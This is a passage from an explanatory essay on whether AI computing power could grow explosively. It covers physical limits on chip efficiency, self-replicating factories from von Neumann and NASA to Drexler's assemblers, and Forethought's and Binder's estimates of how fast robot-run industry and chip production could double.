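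A working computer probably couldn't get that close. Heat would keep randomly flipping bits that had so little energy, and Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. That would reduce the three million to between 30,000 and 300,000. Reversible computing could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit by never erasing information, but it would require very different circuits.

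### Forethought's estimates for each loop

Forethought has made similar estimates for all three feedback loops and calls them a rough research note.

| Loop | Possible increase in effective computing power | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About a trillionfold | Training can become far more efficient than human learning |
| Chip technology | About 200-fold with present transistors, or a millionfold or more near Landauer's limit | Energy per calculation is what matters |
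| Chip production | About 300,000-fold on Earth | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold and solar power raises total energy use 3,000-fold |
| Chip production in space | A further billionfold | Solar panels capture all the sun's energy |

The software estimate is the least certain. It starts from a guess that the first AI to match top human experts will need 100,000 times as much computing for training as a person uses in a lifetime of learning. Forethought then multiplies this by 10,000 to 10 billion, because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible brain. This gives a range for software alone of a billionfold to a thousand-trillionfold.

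The estimate for chip production depends more on energy than on fabs. A 100-fold increase would bring AI's electricity use to 10% to 30% of today's total. A further 3,000-fold increase would require an enormous expansion of solar power, which better chip designs could not replace.

### Why a high ceiling doesn't mean fast growth

Davidson and colleagues argue that distant limits matter for speed because they give accelerating growth longer to build up before it stops. This is correct if growth is already accelerating. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if each round has to wait for a fab, a distant limit doesn't make the next round faster.

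The time needed to reach the limit depends heavily on how fast chip production grows. A 300,000-fold increase is about 18 doublings. Davidson and colleagues consider it conceivable that computing power could one day double about every day, in which case 18 doublings would take less than three weeks. At the 12-month doubling time of Nvidia's revenue, the same increase would take 18 years. If chip production grew by 30% a year, like ASML's planned EUV capacity, it would take 48 years.

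According to Ho and colleagues, the energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, the 207-fold improvement they think present transistors allow would take about 21 years from the H100. Forethought warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before any physical limit does.

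## Could self-reproducing factories make computing power grow exponentially?

To make more EUV machines, ASML has to hire people and buy parts from suppliers who have to do the same. But if factories could build more factories without extra people, each new one would increase the rate of building, so output would grow exponentially even if nobody improved the design.

Suppose each dollar of machinery makes *a* dollars' worth of new machinery a year, while a share *d* of the stock wears out. The stock then grows at a rate of *a* − *d* and doubles every ln 2 / (*a* − *d*) years. If *a* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.1, it doubles every 1.7 years. If designs kept improving, *a* would keep rising and growth would be faster than exponential. Machines already make machines, but they can't make the workers that a new factory also needs.

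### What the machinery has to copy

*Are self replicating machines feasible* identifies nearly 100% closure of matter, energy and information as the critical requirement. Closure is the share of its own needs that a system can meet. For matter, this means refining the raw materials and making every part and the tools that make them. For energy, the power supply has to grow with the factory. Information includes the designs, the control software and whatever the system needs to find and repair faults. Each additional kind of part needs its own manufacturing processes, so designers would try to reuse a few standard parts.

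Even a small gap in closure can severely limit growth. If a factory makes a share c of each copy's mass and can import at most I tonnes of parts a year, it can add at most I / (1 − c) tonnes a year. The table shows this limit for a 100-tonne factory that could otherwise double every year but can import only 10 tonnes a year.

| Share of mass made locally | Total after 5 years (tonnes) | Total after 10 years (tonnes) |
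|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 1,100 |
| 99% | 2,600 | 7,600 |
| 99.9% | 3,200 | 42,800 |
| 100% | 3,200 | 102,400 |

In the first three rows, growth is exponential until imports run short, and linear after that. The factory could pay its suppliers to expand, but then it could grow only as fast as they do. If every copy needs new chips and chip output rises by 30% a year, the number of factories can't keep doubling annually.

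Mass is a poor guide to manufacturing difficulty, since a processor weighs very little but is one of the hardest things to make. A remote factory could sensibly import its chips, but that doesn't help if the factory's purpose is to produce more computing power.

### Von Neumann's machines and NASA's lunar factory

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to study machine reproduction seriously. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) recounts his answer to a common objection, that a self-reproducing machine would need a description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. He imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts, following instructions on a tape. It picks up parts, throws back the wrong ones, and joins the right ones together. When it has built a second machine, it copies its tape onto the second machine's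 blank one and switches that machine on. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the original machine first follows it and then copies it.

Von Neumann also wanted a version he could treat mathematically. He used a grid of squares, as his colleague Stan Ulam had suggested. Each square was in one of 29 states, and its next state depended on its current state and those of its four neighbours. He showed that a pattern on this grid could carry out any computation and build any machine that the grid's parts allowed, including a copy of itself. He wrote little about whether each machine could build a better one.

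This proved that self-reproduction involves no logical contradiction, but it doesn't show how fast or costly the process would be, because the parts were already supplied. NASA's team gave the extreme example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. A robot factory that buys finished chips also depends on parts made elsewhere, though to a lesser degree.

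The team met for ten weeks in 1980 and proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. The seed would use only local resources and established processing techniques, and grow into a system that could copy itself. People on Earth could alter the design of later copies. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, the team chose 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly launch that much. The figure did not come from a complete design. To prove closure, engineers would have had to list every screw, spring and rod in the factory and show that it could make each one. The team instead argued that closure was plausible and described a procedure for finding gaps and removing them one by one.

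NASA never built the factory. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes an easier start, using remotely operated equipment that can make only some of its own parts. Later generations make more of their parts until the industry needs no imports. In the paper's model, 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years grow into 156 tonnes of equipment with 60 humanoid robots, or as much as 40,000 tonnes with 100,000 robots. If all 12 tonnes had arrived at the start, the mass would have doubled every 5.4 years in the low case and every 1.7 years in the high case. The two results differ by a factor of 256, so the model is of little use for prediction. Chips would probably be among the last parts such an industry could make.

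### Drexler's molecular assemblers

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler made predictions about automated engineering and also proposed shrinking the self-copying factory to the size of a bacterium or smaller. His "assembler" would hold reactive molecules in exact positions to build objects almost atom by atom. A complete system might contain a billion atoms. If it placed a million a second, about the working rate of a fast enzyme, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds.

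If only the first assembler made copies, it would make 36 in ten hours. If every copy also made copies, there would be 2³⁶ assemblers, or about 69 billion, in the same time. If each weighed as much as a billion carbon atoms, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg, together they would weigh a tonne in about 18 hours. Drexler calculated that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but noted that they would run out of chemicals long before that.

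If molecular assemblers can work, they would change chipmaking more than any other proposal of this kind. They would build computers from molecules, as they would any other product, without masks, lithography machines or a fab.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that Eric Drexler's proposed molecular assemblers could not work. He wrote that controlling a chemical reaction means controlling all the atoms around it, and there isn't room for that many manipulator arms (the "fat fingers" problem). Atoms would also stick to the arms ("sticky fingers"). Drexler replied in open letters in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's protein builders, already do precise chemistry without them. In their final exchange, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published that December, Smalley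 answered that enzymes need water and so can't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler said his machines would push reactive molecules together mechanically instead of using enzymes.

Smalley's argument works against a machine that can build anything by gripping every atom, though it is less convincing against one that uses a limited set of reliable reactions. Lee and Ho at Cornell had already used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to bond a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom in 1999. But making one bond on a cold surface is far from making a billion, and Drexler had no experiment that came closer.

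The US National Research Council assessed the idea in *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the government's nanotechnology programme. It accepted that theorists could calculate how such systems might perform, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions they would carry out, or how fast, accurate and efficient they would be. It recommended funding research that produced experimental demonstrations.

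The error rate alone could determine whether self-reproducing factories multiply quickly. If a single misplaced atom ruined a copy, then with one error per billion placements, 37% of copies would work and the population would double in about 37 minutes. With ten errors per billion, only 0.005% would work, and doubling would take about six months. A real design could tolerate some errors, but nobody knows how many.

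Drexler had meanwhile moved away from free-floating replicators. *Nanosystems* (1992) describes machines fixed in place inside a factory, passing parts along and joining them into larger blocks. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that self-contained replicators were unnecessary. A factory that depends on outside instructions and special raw materials can't reproduce on its own, but it could still build a second factory when told to, so exponential growth remains possible.

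Progress in the laboratory has been much slower than *Engines of Creation* suggested. Researchers can remove single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface with a microscope tip and put phosphorus atoms in the gaps. In 2025, an Australian group that uses this method reported an 11-qubit quantum processor. The method is useful for devices that need only a few precisely placed atoms, but at one atom a second, building a billion-atom assembler would take 32 years. Protein design, the route Drexler first suggested, has advanced quickly, but designed proteins are not general-purpose builders.

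No one seems to have published an example of a molecular machine of the kind Drexler described building a working copy of itself. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* still lists atomically precise manufacturing as the last phase of industrial growth. The fourth part of Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, from 2026, groups atomically precise manufacturing with speculative technologies and excludes it from the main estimates.

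### Forethought's industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a kind of self-reproducing industry that would need no new chemistry. A network of factories would make the parts, machines and robots, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Forethought expects this to begin after AI has automated most mental work, and to pass through three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, using cameras and sensors to advise each one. Forethought guesses that better workers would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it, and people moving from office jobs would double it again, for a one-time gain of roughly tenfold. The gain would probably be smaller in fabs, where machines already do most of the handling. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, so machines can make more machines without human labour. In the third, machines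 shrink towards the molecular scale, since smaller machines can copy themselves faster.

Forethought estimates the initial doubling time for robot factories in two ways. One compares the value factories add in a year with the value of their physical capital. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (Forethought prints "billions", but the figures must be trillions). At that rate, factories that made only factories would need about two years to produce their own value, or 1.4 years if each new factory started producing immediately. Forethought expects AI management and round-the-clock operation to shorten this to a year or less.

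The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But the $100,000 price assumes that the factories already exist. If a factory's cost is normally spread over ten years of production and the number of robots must double in one, each robot's price has to include ten times as much of that cost. Allowing for this raises the estimate to one or two years, and free AI labour in design and management might halve that.

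Both methods value the output at today's prices and assume robots as skilled as humans, which don't exist yet. The estimate in Forethought's main text is about a year, but an appendix ends with "a few years".

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* reports that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that production was doubling every six months from a tiny base. They also made 570,000 of the robotic arms that factories already use, but that number was doubling only every eight years. In the most comparable cases, wars and similar shocks have raised production growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times. Epoch AI thinks a shock of this size could make production of mature kinds of robot double every 10 to 16 months, even with human workers running the factories.

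Forethought also expects growth to speed up, because products get cheaper as companies make more of them. It estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the first doubling took one year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three doublings would take three years and the next three would take 18 months. If this pattern continued indefinitely, all the doublings together would take six years.

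Forethought extrapolates the cost trends to 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, about as many as could run on 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth at 100 watts each. The resulting doubling time is a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the trend. No factory could copy itself in under a second, so the trends must fail before that point. Forethought gives more weight to a comparison with animals. Fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks, so it treats days or weeks as the limit. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* on LessWrong objected that evolution need not have found the fastest possible replicator. That is fair, but factories would also have to make chips, which animals don't, and this could slow their doubling.

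### A calculation from industrial accounts

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar answer with much better data. The paper uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with other tables that show how much equipment each industry holds. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace human workers and that all other production methods stay the same, then uses von Neumann's method to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything.

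The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that, after allowing for costlier raw materials and six-month delays for buildings, physical output doubles in 1.2 years if plants run at the level they could sustain in a national emergency, and in nine months if they never stop. If people consume part of the output, these doubling times rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years, respectively, under one plausible savings rule.

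An economy can't switch to self-reproducing factories at once, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, energy output takes four to five years to double under the most plausible assumptions. With half of output reinvested and a six-month construction delay, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next takes 2.3. Starting late or small makes surprisingly little difference. In a simpler model, investing 13% of output in automated factories doubles the economy in about five years, and investing 0.1% doubles it in about twelve.

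This is the best evidence for the industrial explosion, because real factories use the recipes in the tables. But it is still a calculation that assumes AI can already do every necessary job. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows an explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

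### Energy, ore, rules and demand

Energy is the tightest of the physical limits. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, it needs ten days to produce enough energy to make another, which limits how fast an economy that runs on such panels can grow. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that, with today's solar technology, the energy sector takes 1.6 years to produce as much energy as it took to build, which limits the whole economy to doubling about every 1.4 years. Binder replies that panels designed to last one year instead of 25 could use far less material, and that the power system could then double in ten days to a month. This design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, so the 1.4-year doubling time is a safer guide to the early years.

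Mining matters less, because it accounts for only about 1% of output. Copper is the hardest of the common industrial metals to supply. The average copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%, and an economy ten times the present size would need roughly 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne, but aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Oil would largely run out once the economy had grown fourfold, which is one reason Binder expects a switch to electricity and doubling times closer to two years.

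Governments could also forbid the build-out. Binder thinks that would only move it to other countries, since any country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer. Davidson and colleagues suggest that China and the Gulf states might host a large part of it because they have strong industries and looser rules. This argument is weaker for advanced chips, because their supply chain runs through the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. One permissive country couldn't easily build that chain alone, and a refusal by any of these five could slow everyone.

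Limited demand seems likely to slow growth eventually, but not at first. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised the problem by asking who would buy a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and he expects rival companies and countries to reinvest heavily anyway. Even with half of output going to consumption, the economy in his model doubles every 20 months.

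Some work may resist automation. Binder argues that if people had to keep doing one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is persuasive for work that most people can learn quickly, but less so for specialised work such as lithography optics, in which a displaced driver couldn't soon become an expert.

### Whether chips would hold everything back

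Several readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought chips would be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chipmaking needs only a small fraction of all physical capital, and that an economy can make up for long delays by building more fabs. He said he had not investigated this in detail.

By his own method, delay alone doesn't rule out rapid growth. He counts half the construction time as the effective delay because spending builds up gradually, so a fab that needs four years to reach full output would have a delay of two. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, tying up a dollar for two years costs as much as spending e^(0.59 × 2), or about $3.25, with no delay. If fabs made up 2% of all capital, the delay would be like raising their share to 6.5%, which a fast-growing economy could afford.

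The 2% is only an illustration, and the tables may understate the true figure. They use the average capital needs of a broader group for each detailed industry, so their figure for a leading-edge fab is only the group's average equipment per dollar of output. They also measure machinery in dollars, which doesn't reveal that a single company makes all the EUV machines. If that company's suppliers can't expand quickly at any price, extra investment in fabs won't help.

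The cost of AI labour is even less certain. Binder assumes that a data-centre installation costing $425,000 can replace about 130 workers. This figure relies on a central estimate of the brain's computing power, and the plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. If an AI worker needed 100 times as much computing, the same installation would replace only 1.3 people, at about $330,000 each, and chips would cost far more than the $30,000 robots they control. Binder accepts that a 1,000-fold increase could slow growth considerably, but expects falling computing costs to remove this obstacle before long.

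Another reader suggested getting around the bottleneck by making older kinds of chip that don't need EUV machines. These use more electricity for the same work, so computing power would depend more on energy. If an older chip needed four times as much energy per calculation, and power supply doubled every two years, it would take four years of growth to make up the difference.
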